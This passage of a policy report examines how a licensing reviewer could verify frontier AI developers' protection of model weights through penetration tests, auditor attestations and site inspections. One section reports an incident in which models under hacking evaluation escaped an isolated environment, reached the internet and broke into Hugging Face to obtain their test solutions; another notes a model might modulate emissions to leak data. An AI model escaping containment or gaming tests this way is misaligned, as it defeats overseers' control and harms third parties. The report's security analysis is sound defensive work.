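The reviewer could prevent much of this by ordering the test itself, choosing the testers and starting on an unannounced day within, say, a year. Someone at the applicant would still have to know about the test, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime and because someone must be able to stop a test that threatens to ruin a training run. As in CBEST, only a small control group could be told, but it is hard to verify that nobody else finds out. In the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Template* (2020), the authority confirms only "to the best of our knowledge" that the defenders were not informed.

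Preparing for a test can improve security. For example, an applicant might permanently remove old logins because it expects to be tested. A second unannounced test a few months later would help distinguish lasting improvements from temporary ones.

An applicant could also tamper with the test. The Bank of England tells testers to report a bank that leaves weak systems out of the scope, warns its security staff of the test, alters the report or presses for a favourable result. Banks must also report testers who manipulate the process. These rules matter more if the test decides whether a developer may train its next model, because the developer could lose a licence worth billions, whereas a bank that does badly in CBEST mainly has to pay for repairs.

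One remedy is to penalise applicants more for interfering with a test than for failing it. If the testers succeeded, the applicant would have to fix the flaw and take another test before training continued, but it would lose its licence if it had interfered with the test.

The NRC is giving its licensees a larger role in testing their own security. After the inspection cycle of 2026 to 2028, it plans to observe a single exercise that each plant runs itself. It wants plants to identify their own weaknesses, and it is also under orders to reduce the burden of regulation. This approach may be reasonable for an industry with decades of results. In a new licensing system, it would let applicants help design the attacks they have to withstand before anyone knew how well applicants usually performed.

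### When nobody has noticed a theft

An applicant with no recorded thefts may have failed to notice one. Tests can help the reviewer decide how much to trust a clean record, because they show how often the defenders notice an intruder.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer starts with a 20 percent estimate that someone has stolen the applicant's weights, and the applicant has detected no thefts. If its staff would notice only 30 percent of thefts, this clean record lowers the estimate to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.80), or about 15 percent. If they would notice 90 percent, the estimate falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2 percent. A clean record is therefore much stronger evidence when the applicant's staff catch the testers hired to break in. A real reviewer should be more cautious, because the staff would probably catch fewer intruders from a state service than from a hired company.

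This also gives the reviewer a reason not to punish applicants for reporting failed attacks. A developer that reports 20 attempted intrusions may be watching its network better than one that reports none.

### What the test report gives away

The testers' full report is close to a guide to stealing from the applicant, at least until the applicant fixes the flaws. In CBEST, the bank goes by a code name throughout and removes server names, commands and staff details before the regulator sees the report.

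An AI reviewer could also work from an edited report that leaves out technical details, such as the name of the server the testers came through. The reviewer would still need to know what the testers tried to take, what help they received, how far they got, how long they stayed unnoticed and whether the applicant has fixed the flaws. But without the technical details, it couldn't tell whether the testers tried hard, so it would have to trust them or have an independent auditor certify the result.

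### An environment described as highly isolated

Applicants are likely to call their systems "isolated" or something similar, and an incident in July 2026 shows why the reviewer should test such claims. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in what it called "a highly isolated environment". The environment allowed network access only to an internal service for installing software packages. The models still escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test.

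OpenAI's description of the environment as "highly isolated" may have been honest, because the environment did restrict what the models could reach. But a highly isolated environment can still have exceptions, and an intruder needs only one of them to fail. Jason Keirstead, an executive at the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the models hadn't needed access to the package service, since someone else could have put the packages in a read-only location for them. He added that high-security tests normally use a hardware data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction.

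The isolation may have been doubtful for some time. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and The Stack mentions earlier tests in which models showed they could escape their environments. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So their analysis can't show when the isolation first failed.

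Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, the week before OpenAI took responsibility, and did not yet know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The attackers in the incident were models that started inside a test environment, not a weight enclave, so it isn't evidence of how well OpenAI protects its weights from outsiders. It does show that a reviewer shouldn't accept a claim of isolation without a list of every permitted connection, including those for software updates. Testers should then start inside the weight enclave and try to get out through each connection. The list is design evidence, but the reviewer needs it because testers may never find a connection that nobody has mentioned.

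## What an independent auditor's attestation is worth

A reviewer that can't examine an applicant's defences itself could rely on an independent auditor who has. The auditor signs a statement, called an attestation, that the applicant's security met certain criteria. The reviewer learns the auditor's conclusion without receiving the network diagrams behind it. Cloud companies already use such statements to satisfy thousands of customers who can't all inspect the same data centre.

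### What the signature covers

How much a reader can conclude from an attestation depends on which requirements the auditor checked, which networks, buildings and teams the auditor looked at, and what period the attestation covers, which may be a single day or a whole year. It also depends on the auditor's access, which can range from reading the applicant's own documents to testing its machines, and on how sure the auditor claims to be. Accountants offer either "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, or "limited assurance", which means roughly that the auditor noticed nothing wrong.

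Even reasonable assurance usually rests on samples. If 2 percent of an applicant's approvals for copying weights were improper and the auditor checked 25 approvals at random, the chance of finding no improper ones would be 0.98²⁵, or about 60 percent. That error rate may hardly matter in a payroll system, but a thief needs only one improper copy of the weights.

### An honest statement about the wrong network

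Suppose an applicant submits a clean auditor's attestation for the 12 months to 30 June. The criteria were sensible, the auditor was competent and every control worked. The audit covered the office network, staff laptops and the customer-facing service. In September, the applicant starts training its next model in a rented data centre that opened in August. The attestation is accurate, but it doesn't cover the machines that hold the new model's weights.

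*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "boundary mismatch" for an audit that doesn't cover the systems that matter. A company may protect its public service well but leave its training machines and weight storage exposed, and a thief can take the weights from there without going through the public service. The paper describes similar mistakes with other causes. An auditor may examine the flagship model but miss a version whose weights the company has sent to a customer's data centre, or the company may change its settings after the auditor leaves, which can make a conclusion misleading within weeks.

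The reviewer could catch most of these mistakes by comparing the audit's boundary with the list of sites in the security plan. The licence could also require the auditor to list everything left out of the audit, and make the attestation lapse when the applicant moves weights to a new site. Brundage and colleagues similarly want conclusions to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them are no longer true.

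### What the existing schemes check

An applicant will probably already hold one or more security certificates. SOC 2 is a report that American accountants write about service companies. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Under FedRAMP, cloud providers hire accredited outside assessors to check their services for the American government. CMMC is the Pentagon's scheme for its contractors.

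| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP (traditional process) | CMMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | General criteria, which the company meets with controls of its own choice | Rules for managing risk, with 93 reference controls that the company may exclude if it gives reasons | NIST's catalogue, with more than 400 controls at the strictest level | 110 NIST requirements at Level 2, and 24 more at Level 3 |
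| Systems covered | The service the company describes | The part of the company named on the certificate | The cloud service inside an agreed boundary | Systems that handle or protect sensitive defence information |
| Period | One day (Type 1) or several months (Type 2) | Three years, with yearly checks | Yearly assessments, with monthly scans in between | Three years, with a yearly statement by the contractor |
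| Depth of access | Interviews, documents and samples | Interviews, documents and samples | The same, plus scans and a penetration test | Interviews, documents and tests of controls |
| Result | An opinion with reasonable assurance | A certificate | Findings, on which a government official bases a decision | A full or conditional pass, or a fail |
| Attackers | Not specified | Those in the company's own risk assessment | Not specified | Level 3 aims at "advanced persistent threats" |

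Security audits differ in what they can prove about the protection of model weights. Under ISO 27001, a company can identify a risk, have its managers accept it and still get the certificate. A SOC 2 report may leave out the cloud host's controls, even if the host owns every machine that holds the weights. Under CMMC, a contractor that scores 80 percent gets a conditional pass if its remaining gaps are minor, but it must close them within 180 days.

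Of the four schemes, CMMC Level 3 comes closest to covering a state-level attacker. NIST wrote its additional requirements for patient, well-funded intruders, a category that roughly matches OC4. FedRAMP and CMMC protect only unclassified information, and the American government has other rules for the secrets that rival intelligence services want most. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 let the company decide much of what it must defend against. None of the four schemes reaches OC5 or requires the eight independent layers or the completely isolated network of SL5. An auditor also couldn't certify that a system stops OC5 operations when RAND doubted in 2024 that anyone could yet build such a system.

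These schemes also weren't written for AI training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the NIST documents behind FedRAMP and CMMC, among others, and found that these standards don't treat weights, or the copies saved during training, as a distinct kind of critical data. They are also written for networks where a company can inspect traffic in transit, but AI chips exchange data too fast for many ordinary monitoring tools. An intruder who gets into the small controllers that administrators use to manage the servers may be able to take over the whole cluster.

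The Foundation for American Innovation recommends building on existing standards, starting from NIST's strictest set of controls and adding rules for AI clusters. The SL5 draft does much the same. A reviewer could treat the existing certificates as an entry requirement, since they give some evidence of the basic security practices that RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed were necessary. An applicant without them would need to explain why.

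### Audits designed for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of a developer's safety and security. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their view as of January 2026.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | The model through an online interface, some internal documents, a few key staff | Any deliberate concealment, or practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
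| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months | Parts of key systems, security documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, detailed logs, and any process or decision | Tampered monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
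| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, short-notice site visits and chips taken apart for testing | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

In January 2026 the paper called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and its dates for reaching them depended on large investments starting soon. Several of its contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they may gain from the recommendations, but they don't claim that the industry is ready for the higher levels.

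An assurance level measures confidence in an audit's conclusion, not the strength of the defences. After an AAL-4 audit, an auditor could be very confident that an applicant has only SL2 security. A licence would therefore have to specify both a security level and an assurance level, for example SL4 security confirmed by an AAL-3 audit.

A reviewer would learn little about theft from an AAL-1 audit, because an auditor who mainly uses the model through an online interface never sees where the weights are. At AAL-2 the auditor can find careless security but assumes that the company isn't deceiving anyone, which is risky when a licence is at stake. Brundage and colleagues say that higher levels may suit cases where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and a company seeking a training licence has such incentives. They see AAL-4 as a possible basis for verifying an agreement between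 the United States and China.

Building tools that can detect deception and persuading developers to open everything to outsiders are harder problems than cost. An audit at 5 million dollars a year would add about 1 percent to the cost of a 500-million-dollar model. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the paper recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may when a client withholds records. The reviewer should do the same, because otherwise applicants will learn to keep their weakest systems confidential.

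### Who acts on the findings

An auditor can report a flaw but can't make a developer fix it. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how other sectors enforce their standards, and compares and rates four governance arrangements for the United States. It draws on seven American security regimes and interviews with experts, and the ratings are the researchers' judgements.

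| Arrangement | Who checks | Consequence of failure | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standard | Inspectors, auditors and government penetration testers | Graduated penalties, suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Government authorisation of suppliers | Outside assessors | Loss of permission to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
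| Certification by an industry consortium | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Loss of the certificate, bad publicity | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government support | Mostly the developers themselves | No formal penalty | Low | Low | Low |

In the fourth arrangement, the government helps by sharing intelligence, vetting staff and lending penetration testers. The middle two arrangements depend most on outside auditors. Strict requirements are hard to impose under either, because a developer that dislikes them can stay out, which it couldn't do if it needed a licence.

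The main lesson from other industries is that regimes work less well when any one element is weak, whether the institution in charge, the requirements, the checks or the enforcement. An auditor's attestation supplies only the checks. The Pentagon had cybersecurity requirements for its contractors but weak checks. For years it let contractors vouch for themselves, then found that many hadn't put the protections in place. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program added outside assessors to requirements that mostly existed already.

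An international licence would most resemble the government-enforced standard. In both, the developer submits a security plan, which officials review, approve and then inspect. But Mitch and colleagues assign this work to an American agency that can set goals for stopping foreign states and send in government hackers. An international reviewer would have to borrow hackers from a member state and would need the host state to enforce a suspension.

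### What the laws and accords of 2026 require

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, which goes beyond the laws of California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The audits apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year.

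The audit covers weight security. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied. But the act sets no minimum level of protection and doesn't specify what kind of attacker the developer must defend against, so a developer could promise modest security, deliver it and receive a clean report.

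The act also shows how to give an auditor access while limiting the spread of secrets. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, but the developer can forbid copies and notes and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer keeps the full report and may remove sensitive details from the versions that go to the public and the state authorities. An international reviewer could accept the restrictions on copying, but it should hesitate to let the applicant edit the report.

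California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. One creates a state registry of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether AI systems have the controls that state law requires. The registry law doesn't mention weights, but California already requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. An audit of those protections would therefore probably have to follow the registry's rules.

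A licence would benefit from one of those rules, which requires the auditor to state the audit's scope, describe anything within it that went unassessed, and report material gaps in the evidence or access. In the example of the rented data centre, the scope alone would have warned an attentive reader.

The other Californian law, SB 813, requires the state to develop criteria by 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organisations". The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), covers risks from AI systems in general and doesn't mention weights. An organisation could lose its designation over lapses in its own cybersecurity, which is sensible because it will hold developers' secrets.

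The external auditors promised under the voluntary White House accord might not examine weight security, because the accord doesn't clearly list it among the controls.

### The applicant pays the auditor

In most of these schemes, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. If the auditor is too strict, the company can hire another one next year.

An auditor's fear of losing clients can make its approval much less informative to the reviewer. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all applicants have SL4 security and that an auditor approves 95 percent of them. If the auditor also approves 20 percent of the others, then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83 percent, of the approved applicants have SL4 security. If that fear raises the 20 percent to 70, the share falls to about 58 percent, little better than the 50 percent among all applicants. The reviewer should ask how often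 an auditor has refused to sign, and which flaws it made other clients fix before signing. An honest auditor may still refuse rarely, since companies often fix problems before the auditor reports.

The new laws address the most obvious conflicts of interest. Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and neither Illinois nor SB 813 lets the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. California's registry law stops auditors from judging their own work. It also bars them from seeking a job with the client during the audit, but they may take one as soon as it ends. An earlier version of the bill, also in CalMatters' record, would have made them wait 12 months.

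Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

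A reviewer could copy the scheme by charging every applicant a fee and choosing the auditors itself. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions but has no instrument for measuring whether a network would stop a foreign intelligence service.

Auditors can depend on a developer for more than fees. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators worked with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but a licensing body would need to budget for its auditors' computing as well as their salaries.

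### Few auditors know state-level attackers

Illinois lawmakers argued about whether enough competent auditors exist. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that nothing in the bill would prevent his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then added qualifications for auditors. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the house, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work.

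Independent auditors can probably do the work that Illinois requires. The final act requires experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but not knowledge of espionage. Someone good at testing a chatbot for dangerous answers may not know how an intelligence service recruits an engineer, and most people who do know have worked for such a service. Even the Pentagon uses its own assessors for CMMC Level 3 instead of private ones.

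An international reviewer has no such staff, and hiring former intelligence officers would create new problems. If they all came from American agencies, a Chinese applicant would reasonably see the audit as an American intelligence operation, and an American applicant would see Chinese auditors the same way. Former officers also remain bound by their agencies' secrecy rules. An auditor might know that a network device has a hidden flaw because her former agency found it. She couldn't tell the applicant or the reviewer, so she would have to either approve the device despite the flaw or reject it without giving a reason.

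Using auditors from different countries would make an attestation easier to trust. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues envisage several independently selected teams, possibly from more than one country and with security clearances. Auditors from rival states would be unlikely to cover up the same weakness. But every additional team has to learn how the defences work, and the applicant's own government might forbid foreign auditors to see the most sensitive parts.

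The reviewer could avoid some of this by asking private auditors only whether the applicant has built what its security plan describes. An auditor needs no secret knowledge to check the boundary, the access lists and the suppliers that different layers share. The reviewer would then need other evidence on whether the plan would stop an attack by a state.

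## What inspectors can verify at a training site

Besides relying on auditors, the reviewer could send its own inspectors to the training site. Much of a security plan describes a building and its equipment, which inspectors can check in person. They can see whether a wall is there, but not whether someone has hidden a flaw in a network card's software.

### Sorting the claims

| How far a visit helps | Claims in the plan | What inspectors can do |
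|---|---|---|
| Visible on site | Walls, guards, shielding, cabling, banned devices, two-person rules | Count the doors, follow the cables, watch a shift change |
| Needs instruments or records | Number of chips, paths out of the network, hardware attestation, access logs | Count, measure and compare records |
| Remains open after a visit | No backdoor in the firmware, loyal staff, no copies elsewhere | Interview staff and look for indirect signs |

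Inspectors can be misled even by what they see directly. If they watch two people enter a room together, they learn that staff know the two-person rule, but the staff may be following it only because they are being watched. The door log for the past six months is better evidence of whether staff follow it when no inspector is present.

Logs are most useful when inspectors compare them. If the computer log shows an engineer working inside the weight enclave at 3 a.m. and the door log shows that she left at 6 p.m. the previous evening, either somebody else used her login or one of the logs is wrong. A thief who wanted to hide this would have to alter both logs.

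Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and set up cameras to check that none leave. They think this could start immediately, without new technology. Their aim is to stop states from training models in secret. To prevent the theft of weights, inspectors should count storage drives even more carefully than chips, because drives keep their data when the power is cut, while a chip's working memory is erased.

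Hardware attestation lets inspectors check what a chip is running. They send the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and a digital fingerprint of the software it loaded at start-up, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The inspectors then check the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against that of the approved version. The random number prevents an impostor from replaying an old answer.

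The proof fails if someone extracts the key. Scher and Thiergart call key extraction the main security problem for chips that report their own location. The proof shows only that the chip runs the approved firmware, the basic software that controls it, not that the firmware is harmless. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip at the factory could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They want developers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, for example by checking that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Inspectors could watch these tests, but a chip with a backdoor might pass them.

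Copies of the weights held elsewhere are even harder to detect. A stolen or undeclared copy could be on a single drive in a safe abroad, and no search of the training site would find it. The most likely source of evidence is a person who helped make the copy or saw it leave. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim, and both have strong precedents. Inspectors should therefore be able to speak to engineers and guards without a manager in the room.

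### The site in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft describes in unusual detail what inspectors might find at a site built to stop state-level attackers. The SL5 Task Force is still building mock data centres with AI companies, according to *Guy*, MATS's profile of one of its engineers. Inspectors would therefore have few real examples to learn from.

The site's network is "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can still link several of the developer's own sites, including city offices, through encrypted cables. Inspectors should therefore expect to find cables leaving the building and ask where each one goes.

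Within this network, the weights stay in single-building enclaves, which may not have direct network connections to each other. Software must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there. Experiments that an AI model designs for itself run on the network outside the enclaves.

The rooms follow parts of ICD 705, the American rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles speech, and there are no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind them, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Wireless devices and videoconferencing equipment are forbidden. Inspectors can time how quickly guards respond to an alarm, which must be within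 five minutes if secrets are left out, or 15 if they are locked away.

Computers also give off faint radio signals from which a nearby attacker may be able to reconstruct data. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might control these emissions to send messages out. They therefore require shielding around the room and around each rack that processes the weights. The rack shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power, across a wide range of frequencies. Inspectors can measure this with a transmitter inside the rack and a receiver outside. But the drafters haven't decided whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels, or whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a whole building. The reviewer would have to settle both points before any site could pass or fail.

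The AI chips, called accelerators, are the last layer. They combine confidential computing, which RAND also calls for at SL4, with encryption of everything they send to each other. Since a chip still has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, it also needs protection against someone who opens it, such as erasing its secrets when it detects tampering. Inspectors can't confirm this protection by looking at a chip and would have to destroy a few to test it.

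### What an outside inspector would change

The draft lets the developer's own security officer accredit these rooms, but Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

An outside inspector can refuse approval more easily than the developer's own officer, who works for executives who have paid for a building they can't use until the officer signs. Inspectors who have seen several developers' sites would also notice when one falls short of the others. They could check whether the parts of ICD 705 the developer chose to follow are enough for everything the licence requires it to protect.

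The company officer's one real advantage is being there every day. A good arrangement would keep the officer's certificate and have inspectors check it. If inspectors found a serious fault in a room the officer had certified, they would have reason to distrust the certificates for all the other rooms.

Inspectors should also come during construction. Once the walls are finished, nobody can see the shielding or cables behind them without drilling.

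### How long a bandwidth cap delays a thief

A bandwidth cap on the weight enclave delays a thief even if nobody notices the theft. The time needed to copy a model is

*t* = 8*S* / (*cB*)

where *S* is the size of the file in bytes, *c* is how many times smaller the thief can make it, and *B* is the cap in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at one megabit (10⁶ bits) per second the copy takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

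| Outgoing limit | 1 terabyte | Compressed fourfold | Compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second (an ordinary fast connection) | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 9 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months | 3 months |
| 13 kilobits per second (RAND's suggestion for SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

The tenfold column follows RAND's cautious assumption about effective size. Under that assumption, a cap of one megabit per second delays the thief by little more than a week. Thiergart and colleagues don't propose a figure, so the reviewer would have to choose one for each model.

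A tight cap also limits what the developer can do. At about four bytes per token, 100 kilobits per second lets out roughly 3,000 tokens a second, enough for about 60 conversations at 50 tokens per second each. This is too little for a public chatbot, but a research team could work within that limit, especially if it analysed results inside the enclave and sent out only summaries, as the drafters suggest. The drafters acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave.

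Inspectors can test the cap by sending out a file and timing it. At 100 kilobits per second, ten megabytes should take just over 13 minutes. They would then have to confirm several other things:

- The limit is built into the hardware, and no administrator can raise it remotely.
- It covers all outgoing traffic together. Ten connections capped at 100 kilobits each would carry a megabit.
- The file is as large as the applicant claims, and the enclave doesn't also hold a smaller version of the model.
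- The applicant has declared every enclave with a copy. A thief who took a third of the model from each of three enclaves would finish in a third of the time.
- Records account for every drive that leaves. The draft has developers move large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, so even a perfect site has one legitimate route around the cap.
- No other path out exists.

The last item matters most because one overlooked gigabit-per-second cable would move the thief from the bottom row of the table to the top.

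### Looking for another way out

An ordinary AI data centre has many connections to the outside. Guo and Tomlinson describe storage systems that take in data from external systems and may share models with outside parties. They also list as threats the small controllers that administrators use to manage the servers, which often have their own network ports. Other connections may include a link for the cooling system's sensors, a contractor's laptop, or a fibre the builders left behind.

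Checking machines one by one is a poor way to find a hidden path for sending model weights out of a site. If one of the site's 1,000 racks contains a hidden transmitter, inspectors who open 100 racks at random have a 10 percent chance of finding it. A shielded room makes the search easier because anything that leaves has to cross the shell. Inspectors can list every door, pipe, power line and cable that passes through the shell, then follow each one to its other end. Weights could still leave on a drive in someone's pocket, or through a connection that someone opens after the inspection.

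A simpler site would be even easier to inspect. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) starts from the steps an AI data centre has to perform and removes everything unnecessary. The resulting design, which is only an exercise, has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what may be brought in. Users have to accept delays and interruptions, and a research team that changes its training code every day might find fixed software intolerable. But Comer and Young are probably right that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefit. Inspectors would certainly prefer checking that a site has no network to checking that its network is secure.

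### What nuclear security missions see

States already let foreign experts examine how they guard nuclear material. Since the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent teams to review this protection under its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The 112th mission ended in Pakistan on 9 October 2026, according to Rediff's *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026).

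Under the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), a mission needs an invitation from the state. The state agrees the scope with the agency, confirms each expert in advance and decides what sensitive information to hand over. The team reviews national laws and rules, then visits one or more sites to see how they work in practice. According to the guidelines, a mission is "not a regulatory inspection", and the team may lack the time or access to judge whether a site's defences would work, which is what a licensing body most needs to know.

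The IAEA treats its report on a visit as "Highly Confidential" and shares it only with the host state, according to an IAEA leaflet (2016). The host receives the report about two months after the visit, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, and the public gets only a press release.

In Pakistan, a team of seven spent 12 days reviewing the national rules and visiting one site, a power plant in Karachi that shut down in 2021 and still stores spent fuel. A former head of Morocco's nuclear regulator led the team, and the experts came from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia. The IAEA then announced that Pakistan had a "robust" security regime and that the team had made recommendations, but did not publish them. Rediff called this a "clean chit", or all-clear, for the country's nuclear weapons in its headline, although the site in its report is a closed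 civilian plant. A licensing body that published only a reassuring sentence about a training site could expect the public to misread it in the same way.

The experts also review each other's countries. Pakistani specialists took part in a mission to China in 2026, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to nuclear safety, security at IAEA Board of Governors*. This spreads good practice, though experts may be gentler with a country whose own experts will soon review theirs.

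States with large nuclear programmes were slow to volunteer. The first mission went to Bulgaria in 1996, and the United Kingdom became the first such state to host one in 2011, according to the IAEA. The missions suggest that states will admit foreign experts to guarded sites on their own terms. A licensing body would need stronger rights, including entry without an invitation and a report that its own decision-makers can read. It could offer approval in return, since an applicant that refused could not train its model.

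### The days between visits

A successful visit also does not ensure that a site stays secure. An IPPAS team visited Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in 2018, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews nuclear security in Japan*. In 2020, a worker there entered the control room with a colleague's pass, and intrusion detectors were out of order for long periods. Japan's regulator barred the owner in 2021 from moving nuclear fuel at the plant. The team could hardly have seen these failures two years ahead, so its visit could not show that the plant was secure in 2020.

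A site can prepare for a visit, as it can for a test, unless the inspectors arrive unannounced. If a fault lasts *d* days and inspectors make *k* visits a year on random days, the chance that at least one visit falls during the fault is 1 − (1 − *d*/365)ᵏ. For a 30-day fault, the chance is 29 percent with four visits and 64 percent with 12. An event that lasts one day has a 3 percent chance of coinciding with at least one of 12 visits. Visits can therefore discourage lasting neglect but will almost never catch a theft in progress, since copying the weights takes only hours if the transfer rate is not capped.

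Inspectors can use seals and sensors to monitor a site between visits. They could seal the unused network ports, the rack doors and the device that enforces the bandwidth cap, and check the seals when they return. A broken seal would show that someone had opened something, though not what they did next, and a skilled intruder may be able to replace a seal convincingly. Sensors can record when a door opened or how much data left. However, a camera or meter that reports to the reviewer from inside an enclave creates another path for data to leave. It would be safer to store the recordings on site for inspectors to read there, or to point the cameras at the doors from outside.

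Inspectors could also be stationed at the site permanently, as the NRC's resident inspectors are at American nuclear power plants. They would notice recurring lapses, such as a door propped open every Friday, and a worried technician could get to know them before deciding to raise a concern. But permanent inspectors would also learn the site thoroughly, which would make them targets for foreign intelligence services, and they may come to see the staff as colleagues. Rotating them every few years would help keep them independent of the staff but would spread knowledge of each site among more people.

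| Arrangement | Best at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Announced visit | Missing walls, equipment or staff | Anything the site can tidy away in time |
| Unannounced visit | Bad habits and lasting faults | Events that last hours or days |
| Seals and sensors | Opened racks, unexpected traffic | Anything beyond the sealed or monitored places |
| Continuous presence | Gradual decline, staff concerns | Hidden changes to software or chips |

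For a site at SL4 or above, the reviewer would probably want every type of inspection, starting with an announced visit because inspectors need documents and guides to understand the layout. At SL3, a few unannounced visits might be enough.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Two leading developers have promised outside evaluators something close to a continuous presence. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever other companies did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

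Embedded evaluators could see what a visiting inspector would miss, such as how often managers grant exceptions to the security rules. But an evaluator who tests models for dangerous behaviour may never enter the data centre, which can be hundreds of miles from the office and belong to a cloud host. Even a skilled evaluator may not recognise an unauthorised network port. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company could withdraw them if the evaluators became inconvenient.

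A licence could build on the pledges by requiring that some of the embedded staff be security specialists, with the right to enter every declared site and report directly to the reviewer. They would need access to logs and rooms, but not to the weights. Evaluators can usually test the model without being able to copy it, and the licence should preserve that restriction.

### Inspectors as a way in

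Inspections also create security risks. An intelligence service could recruit an inspector or tamper with an inspector's equipment without their knowledge. A network tester that inspectors plug into the enclave could carry malicious software in or data out.

The inspectors' equipment is the easier problem. Inspectors could bring two identical sets of instruments and let the host choose one for the visit and take the other apart. The set they used would stay on site, so nothing recorded in its memory could leave. The escorts that the SL5 draft requires would also log everything the inspectors do.

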